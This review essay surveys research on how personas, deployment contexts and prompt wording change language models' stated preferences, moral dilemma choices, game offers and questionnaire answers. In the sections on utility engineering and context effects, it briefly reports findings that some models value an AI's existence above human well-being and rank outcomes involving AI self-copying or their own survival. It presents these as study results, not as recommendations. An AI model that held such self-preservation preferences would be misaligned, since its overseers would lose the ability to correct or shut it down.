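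Kim and colleagues also found that personas shift the models' decisions more than the same attributes shift people's. This comparison needs care because an experimenter can assign a persona at random, while a human player's politics is correlated with age, country and education. People in the same group also disagree with one another. If 60% of conservatives and 40% of progressives would spare the higher-status group, their AMCEs are +0.2 and −0.2. A model that could predict these percentages accurately, but always gave the more likely answer for its persona, would have AMCEs of +1 and −1, exaggerating the difference between the groups.

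### Labels, refusals and blame

Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's generator for the text dilemmas, which Kim and colleagues followed, distributes attributes unevenly between the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2". If Case 1 spared the younger group in 60% of dilemmas, a model that always answered "Case 1" would have an AMCE of 0.2 for youth without considering age. When Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas, some models chose more or less at random on several factors. Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's preferences.

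Giving every persona the same dilemmas removes this bias from the comparison only if the personas don't affect how often the model picks Case 1. Refusals can cause a similar problem. Llama 2 gave a usable answer to about 80% of the dilemmas in Oh and Demberg's replication, and the analysis drops the rest. If one persona refuses more often than another, the two sets of AMCEs come from somewhat different dilemmas. The distance between two neutral wordings of the same prompt would be a useful baseline, since a distance of 0.48 between personas is weaker evidence of a persona effect if, for example, relabelling the options produces 0.3.

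Persona can have a main effect when the answer is a rating. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) had models judge everyday moral dilemmas on a scale where a score below 3 leans toward blaming the person who tells the story. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without a persona. Its scores varied significantly with the persona's age, gender, country, politics and personality, and personas aged 60 tended to blame the narrator more. But the average stayed below 3 for every persona group. All the models except Qwen3-235B blamed narrators more than people did. GPT-4o's lean toward blame is closer to a disposition, in the sense of a tendency that holds across a stated range of personas. The Moral Machine's forced choices cannot reveal this kind of disposition.

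### Newer models as respondents

*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) reran six published conjoint studies, including Ono and Burden's candidate experiment, with models in place of people. Each simulated respondent had the demographic profile of a real one and saw the same choices. The newest of the five models was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

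The models got the direction of an attribute's effect right for around 70% of attribute levels. They were much less accurate about its size, with a typical error often above 0.05, as large as the median average marginal component effect (AMCE) in 15 well-known conjoint experiments. They matched effects within subgroups less well than overall effects, and none reproduced individual respondents' choices to the required standard. Changing the model often moved an estimate by more than its sampling error, while changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, usually mattered much less.

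All the models passed one test, on how often respondents chose profiles with each attribute level. I would not put much weight on this test alone, because someone choosing blindly among random profiles would produce fairly similar frequencies.

 The models may also have seen the published results during training, so Hung and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound.

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, avoided that last problem by collecting the model's answers before the human results were public. They gave GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied randomly in income, age at death, hardship at work and other attributes. They estimate that the model picked the life most people preferred in 86 to 92% of pairs. The income it would give up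 for a longer life or an easier job was within 50% of the human figure. So a newer model can come fairly close to people's average preferences, at least in this domain. But the experiment did not compare contrasting personas, where Hung and colleagues' models did worse.

The best evidence on personas in the newest models comes from ordinary surveys. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave three models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, the demographic profiles of real respondents. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme, but it answered all the questions for a persona in a single call, so its earlier answers may have influenced the later ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) similarly reports that political views explain about 10% of the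 variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% in the models'.

Variance shares exaggerate the contrast somewhat. In the invented example, where 60% of conservatives and 40% of progressives give the same answer, politics explains only 4% of the variation among people, because most of it lies within each group. It explains all of the variation in a model that always gives each group's likelier answer. But *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* also found that the gap itself between simulated Democrats and Republicans was too wide. The exaggeration Kim and colleagues found in political personas therefore seems to persist in newer models, though these surveys did not randomise attributes as a conjoint experiment does.

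Personas can also bring a model's answers closer to human preferences. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for doing this on dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine in 20 countries. For each country, the method combined four personas based on World Values Survey data, three for different age groups and one for the country as a whole. It reduced the distance from that country's human preferences by 10 to 24% in six of seven models. A single paragraph describing the country's values hardly changed the answers. The method also pulls each decision toward the average of earlier decisions for the same country, so the personas account for only part of the improvement.

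### Stereotype, instruction or changed priorities

When a conservative persona changes how a model's choices depend on social status, the model may be reproducing a stereotype of conservatives or following an instruction to play a part, or the persona may have changed how the model weighs the outcomes. The choices alone are consistent with all three explanations.

The first two explanations are compatible. A prompt that assigns a political identity does not mention pedestrians' status, so the instruction can explain why the model plays the part but not how it treats status. The model has to fill that in from what it has learned about the group, and the survey results suggest that it fills in too much. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) adds that a stated attribute can shift attributes the prompt leaves unspecified, a failure of information equivalence. A political persona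 might change the model's answers partly through the age or religion it suggests.

Researchers could test the stereotype explanation by asking the model, in separate runs, to predict how a typical conservative would choose. If the persona's choices differed from those predictions, a stereotype alone would not explain them. If they matched, the test would not settle the question, since a model could use the same beliefs to predict a character's choices and to set its own priorities while playing that character.

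### A shared representation of preference

Gilg and colleagues looked for changed priorities inside Gemma-3-27B. They used the probe they had trained to predict the model's preferences as the default assistant, which were measured from its choices between pairs of tasks in a pool of 6,000. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" barely changed these preferences, which correlated at 0.975 with those measured without it.

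The next experiment compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. On average, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower with the default assistant and 1.15 points higher with an evil persona. A second probe, trained on a separate network that encodes the text of the conversation, still scored the harmful tasks lower under the evil persona. This suggests that the first probe measures something about the model's preferences, beyond the wording of the prompt and the task.

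The probe also gives a direction in the network's activations. The researchers steered the model by adding this direction to the activations for the words describing one task and subtracting it from those for the other. As they went from full steering against a task to full steering toward it, the default assistant's rate of choosing it rose from about 1% to 99%. The same direction, derived from the assistant alone, raised the average rate across six other personas from about 5% to 95%. The seven personas do not represent preferences identically, but a probe trained on any one of them predicted another's preferences better than expected from how similar their preferences were.

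When Gilg and colleagues steered the evil persona toward a harmless task, it chose that task. If the direction represented only obedience to the persona prompt, steering should have pushed the persona toward harmful tasks, whichever task was boosted. They also tried prompts that pull both ways, such as a love of mathematics and a dislike of cheese, followed by a mathematics problem about cheese. These prompts don't specify which preference should win, yet the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the resulting changes in preference. Gilg and colleagues accept that this does not rule out every explanation based on instructions, or on steering making one task more noticeable.

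These results make it plausible that a persona changes a model's priorities as well as its words, but they concern tasks rather than dilemmas about whom to save. Several of the persona prompts also state what the character enjoys, while a demographic label leaves the model to infer it. The evidence is weaker for the larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, where the evil persona narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless tasks without reversing it, and steering had no comparable effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to compress its personas' preferences into shared representations, while a larger one has the capacity to keep them separate.

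## The same choices inside a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay

The Moral Machine experiments changed the persona and kept the dilemmas the same. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) assigned no persona and instead changed the task in which a model makes a choice, which the paper calls the deployment context. Models chose between two countries, or between two outcomes such as saving 100 dogs and receiving $100, while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script.

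### The claim that models have stable utilities

The main claim under test comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes came from a set of 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot. They repeated each question 20 times, ten in each order, to estimate how often a model chooses one outcome over the other.

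They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers that express how much a model values each outcome, that would reproduce these frequencies. In their statistical model, the probability of choosing outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ is

$$\Pr(\text{choice of } x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the average utility of $x$, $\sigma_x^2$ is its variance, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu_x$ is 1 higher than $\mu_y$ and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

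The utilities fit large models well. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities predicted the usual choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 92.0% of the pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for random answers. The largest models also rarely contradicted themselves by choosing $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and then $z$ over $x$. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow, and that some of these values are alarming, such as placing an AI's existence above human well-being.

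They also checked that the results held when the question was translated, reworded or preceded by unrelated text. But they did not put the question inside another task, so a model could pass all these checks and still have one coherent set of utilities in a news article and a different one in a vlog.

### Five contexts and 1.2 million choices

Trhlik and colleagues put one line before each question and another after it. In every closing line, they also told the model to state which option it preferred.

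| Context | Line before the question | Start of the line after it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | "Write a comparison" |
| News | "You are writing a news article." | "Write a news article" |
| Reddit | "You are writing a Reddit post." | "Write a Reddit post arguing your position" |
| School | "You are writing a school essay." | "Write a school essay analysis" |
| Vlog | "You are writing a vlog script." | "Write a vlog script" |

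The five models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B-MoE, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each could write up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) before its final choice, and a system message forbade ties and refusals.

The first experiment used 15 countries and six traits. Four traits are subjective: better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, are more or less measurable. With 105 pairs of countries, five contexts, both orders and 20 repeats, each model made 126,000 choices. The second experiment used 50 outcomes, mostly modelled on those of Mazeika and colleagues, and added 122,500 choices per model. The total across all models is about 1.24 million. Every pair appears in every context, so differences between contexts cannot come from a different mix of questions.

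### Countries

In an earlier audit, Kerche and co-authors asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions of this kind and concluded that it consistently favours the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such preferences hold across contexts by making 300 comparisons, one for each pair of contexts within each model and trait. The choices differed significantly in 111 of them (37%), where chance alone would produce about 15. The share was 40% for the subjective traits and 31% for the other two.

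The size of the shifts is easier to see in the ranking. Subtracting the average rank of the seven northern countries from that of the eight southern ones gives a gap, which is 7.5 if every northern country ranks above every southern one. For Llama-3.3-70B, the gaps were:

| | Neutral | News | Reddit | School | Vlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective traits | 2.68 | 2.61 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 0.67 |
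| Democracy and life expectancy | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 |

The vlog removed most of this model's northern lean on subjective traits but didn't change the factual gap. Across the five models, the subjective gap varied by 1.9 places on average. Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned toward the Global South on subjective traits, so Kerche and co-authors' finding doesn't hold for every model either.

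Trhlik and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to test whether any change to the prompt would have had the same effect as changing the context. Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), rewording in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%, the rate expected by chance). Rewording moved a country by 0.36 places on average and never moved the north–south gap by more than about a third of a place. The context effect also appeared with the new wording.

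The rewording was fairly gentle, though. For example, it replaced "writing" with "producing" or "composing", and "declare" with "state". Changing the tone or length of the instructions might have affected the choices more. Earlier robustness checks mostly covered small changes of wording, and the comparison shows that context matters more than these.

### Why the neutral context is not the average

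All five models leaned further north in the neutral context than on average across the five contexts. This is a reason not to treat the neutral prompt as showing a model's own view and the other contexts as departures from it. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average gap is 2.08, and the neutral gap of 2.68 is the largest in any context. An audit that used only the neutral prompt would capture only one end of this model's range.

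In the experiment on outcomes, the neutral ranking was the second most different from the others, after Reddit's. The neutral prompt also produced a recognisable style in the country comparisons, with a formal register close to that of the news articles and more hedging words, such as "perhaps", than in any other context.

Leaving out the task is therefore like leaving out the persona, because the neutral prompt still sets the task of writing a comparison. The equal-weight average of 2.08 isn't the model's true average either, because people don't ask for vlog scripts and school essays equally often.

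### Outcomes and exchange rates

The 50 outcomes cover money, human lives in seven world regions, animals, AI systems gaining power, the model's own survival and world events. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. This supports Mazeika and colleagues, but the test is easy to pass because the outcomes range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Any two rankings that put disasters near the bottom and cures near the top will correlate strongly.

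Within this broad order, about 61% of outcomes still changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the average shift was 2.5 places out of 50. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's school essays, preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself ranked above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. The same was true for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts.

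Trhlik and colleagues describe human life and self-preservation as especially unstable, but the evidence on self-preservation is thin. It rests on only four outcomes, and three of the five models ranked them the same way in every context.

Exchange rates were less stable than rankings. To calculate an exchange rate, the researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. Suppose preventing a death has a utility of 3 in both the neutral context and the school essay, while saving 100 elephants has a utility of 1 in the neutral context and 2 in the essay. Preventing the death ranks higher in both contexts, but the exchange rate between the two outcomes halves, from 3 in the neutral context to 1.5 in the essay.

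For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The rates in any two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Some pairs of outcomes changed by a factor of more than 38, but such extremes mean little because a ratio can become very large when the utility in its denominator is near zero. The exchange rates were also calculated from utilities, not from asking the models directly how many elephants, for example, they would give up for a life.

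The largest qualification comes from a rerun of the experiment on Qwen3-30B. Mazeika and colleagues had asked for an immediate answer, while Trhlik and colleagues let the models write first. In the rerun, Qwen also had to answer immediately. Its median change in exchange rates fell from 2.33 to 1.36, and the average correlation between its rankings rose from 0.95 to 0.98. Writing the article or essay seems to amplify the effect of context. The longer format is closer to how people use these models, but the results support the original claim more strongly when the model answers immediately, as it did in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment.

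The claim therefore holds only for very different outcomes, which models rank consistently across these tasks. Exchange rates and choices between outcomes of nearly equal value depend on the task, and they underlie some of the most striking conclusions, such as how many lives in one country equal one in another. The models could still be coherent within each context. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly describes a model's values as a probability distribution that context shapes, rather than a fixed point.

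Even coherence within a single context is in dispute. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found significant incoherence in the most capable models it tested and no sign that it disappears as models become more capable. Models were less incoherent when they had time to reason. That improvement is compatible with the Qwen result, because reasoning could make a model's choices more consistent within a task while also making them depend more on that task.

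### Which models depend most on context

Llama-3.1-8B had the fewest significant country comparisons (15 of 60) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most (33 of 60). Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context may increase with capability, though other measures from the same study complicate this.

| Model | Significant country comparisons (of 60) | Country choices that stayed the same in both orders | Average shift in outcome rank (places) | Median change in exchange rates (factor) |
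|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 76% | 2.7 | 1.69 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 74% | 2.9 | 2.49 |
| Qwen3-30B-MoE | 21 | 70% | 3.0 | 2.33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 82% | 1.5 | 2.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 86% | 2.6 | 3.68 |

Claude's outcome ranks moved about as far as Llama-3.1-8B's, but its exchange rates changed more. Claude also answered more consistently when the order of the options was reversed, which makes a shift of a given size easier to detect. The number of significant results therefore depends on both the size of the effects and the consistency of the answers.

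A rerun of the country experiment shows how misleading the count can be. When Llama-3.3-70B had to answer immediately, the number of significant comparisons rose from 22 to 41, but the difference between the neutral and vlog north–south gaps fell by about half, from 2.01 places to 0.97.

### Whether a task also assigns an identity

Trhlik and colleagues varied the task because a task, unlike a persona, does not specify whom the model should act as. The vlog may be an exception, as they partly recognise, because its script is in the first person and the model has to speak as the user who will deliver it. Without the vlog, the subjective gap in Llama-3.3-70B varies by 0.47 places instead of 2.01, so most of the north–south shift in that model could come from a change of speaker.

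The objection is weaker for the outcomes, where the average shift was about 2.3 places in comparisons involving the vlog and 2.7 in the others. Reddit caused the largest shifts.

But Reddit posts and school essays also suggest an author. A model asked for a school essay may infer that a teenager will hand it in, much as readers in Dafoe and colleagues' experiment inferred a country's wealth from the word "democracy". Fourteen of the 50 outcomes also contain the word "you". In "You owe someone $10,000", it may refer to the model in the neutral context and to a pupil in the school essay. An attempt to shut "you" down hardly makes sense if "you" is a human vlogger.

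Another difference in the instructions is that only the Reddit prompt asks the model to argue its position. In that context, Claude ranked debts and a housing crash higher than it did elsewhere, which may reflect a taste for provocative posts more than a change in its values. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants.

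An experiment could separate the speaker from the task by varying them independently. For example, researchers could ask for vlogs and news columns in both the first and the third person, and give the speaker the same stated background in each. They could also ask the model afterwards which option it would choose itself, but that answer would still come from the default assistant in a conversation about vlogs.

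### Allocation games at the Federal Reserve

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper that the Federal Reserve published in January, looked at both framing and personas. It tested ten open-weight models, most with 7 to 27 billion parameters, in a version of the dictator game. The model offers another player a share of a pot of money. If the other player accepts, they split the pot as offered, and if not, the model keeps all of it. A selfish player would offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, but Gemma 3 offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little.

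The researchers then assigned the models 60 personas from a synthetic dataset that matches the US population. Each description gives details such as age, occupation, education and city, and sketches the person's character. The researchers collected about 25,000 responses per model. The personas explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but between 1% and 6% in the six other models for which the paper reports this figure. Moving the description between the system prompt and the user's message also changed Gemma 3's offer by 18.5 percentage points.

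The personas did influence the models' responses. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, justified an offer of 45% in accounting terms, so the persona changed the explanation but not the near-equal split. But most of these personas are ordinary people, such as a secretary in her fifties, whose descriptions don't imply a particular offer. Opposing political personas, which had large effects in the Moral Machine dilemmas, are a stronger manipulation. A persona described as greedy might have changed the offers much more.

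To test framing, Cook and colleagues kept the payoffs the same and changed the story. In one version, a landlord decides how much to reduce a tenant's rent. In another, the user has yen left over from a trip and can sell them to an acquaintance at a discount. The table gives the estimated offers when the model acts as an adviser and does not explain its answer.

| Model | Original game | Rent reduction | Discount on yen |
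|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 22% | 39% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 23% | 16% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 26% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 13% | 0% |

Most offers fell, often by a lot, so reframing usually moved these models toward self-interest. But Phi 4 was as generous with the yen as in the original game, and the rent story made Gemma 3 more generous. The paper suggests that the new stories work partly by making the models less likely to recall research on the dictator game.

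The point of view also mattered. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% when advising Player A, 16% when playing against the user and 44% when told that it was Player A facing Player B. An obvious explanation for the low advice figure is that only that prompt gives Player A the goal of getting as many points as possible. The other two prompts state no such goal, yet their offers differ by 28 percentage points. However, those prompts also differ in who receives the money, and "You are Player A" is itself a minimal persona.

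For Mistral Small 3.2, point of view, the size of the pot and whether the prompt asked for reasons together explained about 85% of the variation in offers, while the personas explained 6%. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments with different factor levels, so they don't measure the general importance of framing and personas. Cook and colleagues tested the personas only on the original game and the new stories only without personas, so they could not detect whether a persona matters more when the situation looks like a business deal.

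In their second task, a job search, the model accepts or rejects a wage offer. From its choices, the researchers estimated a discount factor, the weight it gives to income in the next period relative to income now. Personas explained at most about 6% of the variation in any model, and only 1% even in Gemma 3. The story again mattered more, but the direction of its effect depended on the model. Compared with a version about selling a financial asset, the job-search version raised the estimated discount factor of Mistral Small 3.1 from about 0.18 to 0.64 and lowered that of OLMo 2 from about 0.96 to 0.44. Averaging these two models would show almost no effect of framing.

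## Questionnaires and classic psychology experiments: wording and recognition as hidden factors

Researchers also give language models the tests that psychologists use on people. In a personality questionnaire, respondents rate how well statements such as "Is talkative" describe them. In a situational judgement test, they read about a problem and say what they would do. The instructions, answer labels and wording of these tests may each affect a model's answers. Famous experiments raise a further problem because a model's training data probably includes descriptions of them and their results.

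### Police officers in difficult situations

In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) built situational judgement tests for police work. In one, an officer backs out of a driveway and knocks over a mailbox. Nobody has seen it, and reporting it means paperwork and perhaps a reprimand. Each of the six possible responses represents one trait from the HEXACO personality model: honesty–humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness. Experts wrote 20 base scenarios, and GPT-4.1 turned them into 4,000 by varying features such as urgency, threat and time of day. GPT-4.1 also wrote the personas, using demographic data, summaries of police memoirs and eight archetypes, such as the "Tough Cop" and the "Lazy Officer".

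Most of the results come from Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model. Differences between scenarios accounted for 38.93% of the variance in its answers and differences between personas for 3.75%, leaving a residual of 57.32%. The persona share is small, but randomly shuffling the persona labels rarely produced one as large (p = 0.002).

That share is a main effect, so it misses any interaction between persona and scenario. An officer who follows procedure when logging evidence but improvises during a burglary could have the same average as one who does the reverse. The calculation leaves such interactions in the residual with random variation, so Yost and colleagues call the persona figure a conservative lower bound on persona-related behaviour. They add that the calculation does not model archetypes and other persona attributes. But the average effects of those attributes are already part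 of the 3.75%, so only their interactions with the scenarios can be in the residual.

It's hard to tell how much of the residual is interaction. The model answered each scenario five times per persona, and the researchers kept only the most common answer, which removes some of the random variation. Only 5.3% of cases had a tie for the most common answer, which the researchers take as a sign that little randomness remains. This is weak evidence, because a model that picks at random between two options can never tie in five answers. Analysing the five answers separately would have distinguished interaction from randomness.

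Data from people show how large such an interaction can be. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyses survey questions that the same people answered on two occasions. Once average differences between questions are removed, stable differences between people account for 6.4% of the variance, and stable interactions between person and question account for 54.8%. Most of the rest is temporary variation. If each person had answered only once, about 94% of the variance would have been a single unexplained residual. After the same adjustment, differences between the police personas account for a similar 6.1% of the variance. The personas' residual need not divide in the same way, but the human data show that a small average effect can accompany a large interaction.

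The published variance shares also seem to depend on numbering the traits alphabetically. Calculating a variance requires numbers, and the six traits have no natural order. For a related analysis, Yost and colleagues numbered them alphabetically from 0 to 5. Applying that numbering to the trait frequencies they report gives a total variance of 2.37, very close to the 2.404 in their decomposition, so they may have used it here too. If so, a switch from agreeableness (0) to conscientiousness (1) adds little to the variance, although these are the two traits whose frequencies vary most between personas. A rough calculation from the same frequencies, treating the traits as unordered categories, puts the persona's share at about 12%.

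The format of a test also affects the traits it measures. Yost and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to give 1,504 personas both the judgement tests and an ordinary HEXACO questionnaire. The correlation between a trait's two scores ranged from −0.12 for honesty–humility to 0.50 for extraversion. In *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) turned questionnaire statements into everyday situations in which 25 models advised a user. The models often described themselves as not very impulsive, but their advice leaned toward impulsiveness. A persona might likewise change how a model describes itself without changing what it does.

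### Prompts that are supposed to mean the same thing

If a persona effect is only a few percent of the variance, an accidental feature of the prompt could easily be larger. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, tested this with 13 open-weight models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used five personas and wrote or collected five versions of each of four other components:

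- the wording of the persona
- the instruction
- the wording of the questionnaire item
- the symbols for the answers, such as 1–5 or A–E

Crossing all five factors gives 3,125 prompts per item. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each of the five answers. They then measured how far probability would have to move, in points on the five-point scale, to turn one distribution of answers into another.

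On the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item personality questionnaire, two supposedly equivalent prompts for the same persona produced results that differed by 0.5 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model. Changing the instruction or the answer symbols, such as from "1–5" to "A–E", usually had a larger effect than rewording the persona or the item.

To compare these artefacts with the personas themselves, Schwager and colleagues calculated

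$$\text{artefact share} = \frac{\text{variation explained by the four prompt components}}{\text{variation explained by the four components and the persona}}.$$

The artefact share exceeded 50% for many items, including some in the 14-billion-parameter models. This is less striking than it may sound, because the share adds up four of the five factors and would be 80% if all five explained equal amounts. Adding up the four is still reasonable for judging a typical study, which fixes one version of each and so risks being wrong about all of them at once.

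The calculation includes only main effects. Schwager and colleagues attribute much of the remaining variation to interactions. For example, an instruction could make one persona more visible than another.

Some of the versions are also not quite equivalent. One instruction tells the model to answer consistently with its description, which reminds it of the persona, while another only announces a psychological evaluation. The persona Antonia Crockett, 28, sometimes puts off reviewing her finances. One rewording omits her name and age and gives her financial struggles. Like those in Cook and colleagues' dictator game, these personas include little about some of what the test measures. For example, Antonia's description doesn't indicate whether she is talkative. Sharper contrasts would presumably have reduced the artefact share, and larger models might reduce it further.

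### Six ways to tell a model who the user is

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) gives the persona to the user and keeps the model as an assistant. It conveys the user's gender, ethnicity or age in six ways. Four of them state the attribute or give a name that suggests it, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two use earlier conversations, written either by real people with that attribute or by a language model imitating them.

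Seven models then answered 1,666 questions, including requests for medical and legal advice, producing about 10.5 million responses. The results under different cues had correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. These high correlations mostly reflect how much the questions differ from one another, as with the rankings of outcomes in Trhlik and colleagues' study.

Although the results correlate across cues, they disagree about the differences between groups, which are what researchers measure when they study bias. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of a task and an attribute for significant differences between groups. They found such differences in 20 combinations when users stated the attribute in their message, in 9 with conversations by real people, and in 1 with a name in the system prompt. The models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated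 the age. On two tasks, the direction of the difference between Black and White users also depended on whether the cue was a conversation or an explicit statement.

A user who writes "I am 60 years old" before a question gives the model a reason to treat age as relevant. The sentence therefore conveys more than the user's age, much as respondents in Dafoe and colleagues' experiment inferred wealth from the word "democracy". Real conversations avoid this problem, but the researchers used only five per persona and did not control their topics, so some of the differences may come from those particular conversations.

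### Why repeating a prompt does not replace new ones

Researchers often run the same prompt many times and report a narrow margin of error. Generalisability theory, which psychologists developed for tests and human raters, explains why that margin can be misleading. It treats the scenarios and wordings in a test as samples from larger sets that the researcher could also have used. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the theory to language models. The researcher runs a pilot study to estimate how much each source of variation contributes to the total variance, then uses these estimates to calculate how precise any planned design would be.

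Suppose a researcher wants one model's average score under one persona. There are $N$ scenarios, $V$ wordings and $R$ repeats of every combination. If there are no interactions, the error variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scenario}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVR}.$$

Repeats appear only in the last term. In an invented example, the variances are 0.9 for scenarios, 0.3 for wordings and 1.4 for repeats, and the researcher can afford a thousand calls to the model:

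| Design | From scenarios | From wordings | From repeats | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, 1 wording, 100 repeats | 0.090 | 0.300 | 0.0014 | 0.39 |
| 50 scenarios, 5 wordings, 4 repeats | 0.018 | 0.060 | 0.0014 | 0.08 |
| 50 scenarios, 20 wordings, 1 repeat | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.0014 | 0.03 |

Repeats have the largest variance of the three sources, but they contribute almost nothing to the error because every design averages a thousand answers. In the first design, a researcher who considered only the repeats would report a margin of error of ±0.07 points, when the correct margin is about ±1.2. More repeats would not help, and the researcher cannot estimate how much wording matters from a single wording.

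If two personas get the same scenarios and wordings, a difficult scenario affects both scores equally and cancels out of the difference. Without interactions, only the repeats would then contribute error, with a variance of 0.0028 in all three designs. But the interaction between persona and scenario does not cancel. If it had a variance of 0.5, it would add 0.1 to the error variance of the difference with 10 scenarios and 0.02 with 50. Choosing enough scenarios for a study like that of the police officers therefore requires knowing how much of the residual is interaction.

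In Messing's data, the main source of uncertainty varies by task. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, three models judged whether responses from four others were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and the judges' disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The average effect of wording contributed less than 0.5%, but its interaction with the judge contributed 12.4%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that used the same number of calls for new questions and then new wordings.

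The answer also depends on which wordings the researcher accepts as equivalent. One MMLU prompt did not ask for a letter, so many responses broke off before giving an answer, and Messing left that prompt out. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the uncertainty from about 3% to 70%. Messing advises treating margins based only on reruns as lower bounds.

Averaging over wordings cannot remove an error that they all share. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data on models that grade requests by language learners. Five repeats raised grading reliability only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. The simulation also included a preference for long answers that every prompt and model shared. This preference was counted as reliable signal, and only a comparison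 with human grades and answer length revealed it.

### Classic experiments, named and disguised

In a famous experiment, the model's knowledge of how people are supposed to behave could cause the same error under every wording. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic psychology experiments on language models with three crossed factors. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, the content was either the textbook version or an invented equivalent, and the model had an agreeable persona, a disagreeable one or none.

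Five experiments produced usable results:

- **Conformity.** In Solomon Asch's experiment, several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. Here the other participants were scripted, and the invented version used strings of symbols.
- **Anchoring.** An arbitrary number shifts a person's estimate of an unknown quantity.
- **Framing.** People prefer a certain outcome to a gamble more often when the prompt describes results as gains than when it describes them as losses.
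- **Sunk cost.** People continue with a failing project because they have already invested in it.
- **Minimal groups.** People favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, such as those who prefer one painter to another.

The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, run without a persona. Conformity is the share of wrong answers that follow the group. An anchoring index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimate moved all the way to the anchor. Each of the other two figures is the difference in the share of choices between two conditions.

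| Effect | People, roughly | Disguised, familiar | Disguised, invented | Named, familiar | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 0% | 83% | 39% |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

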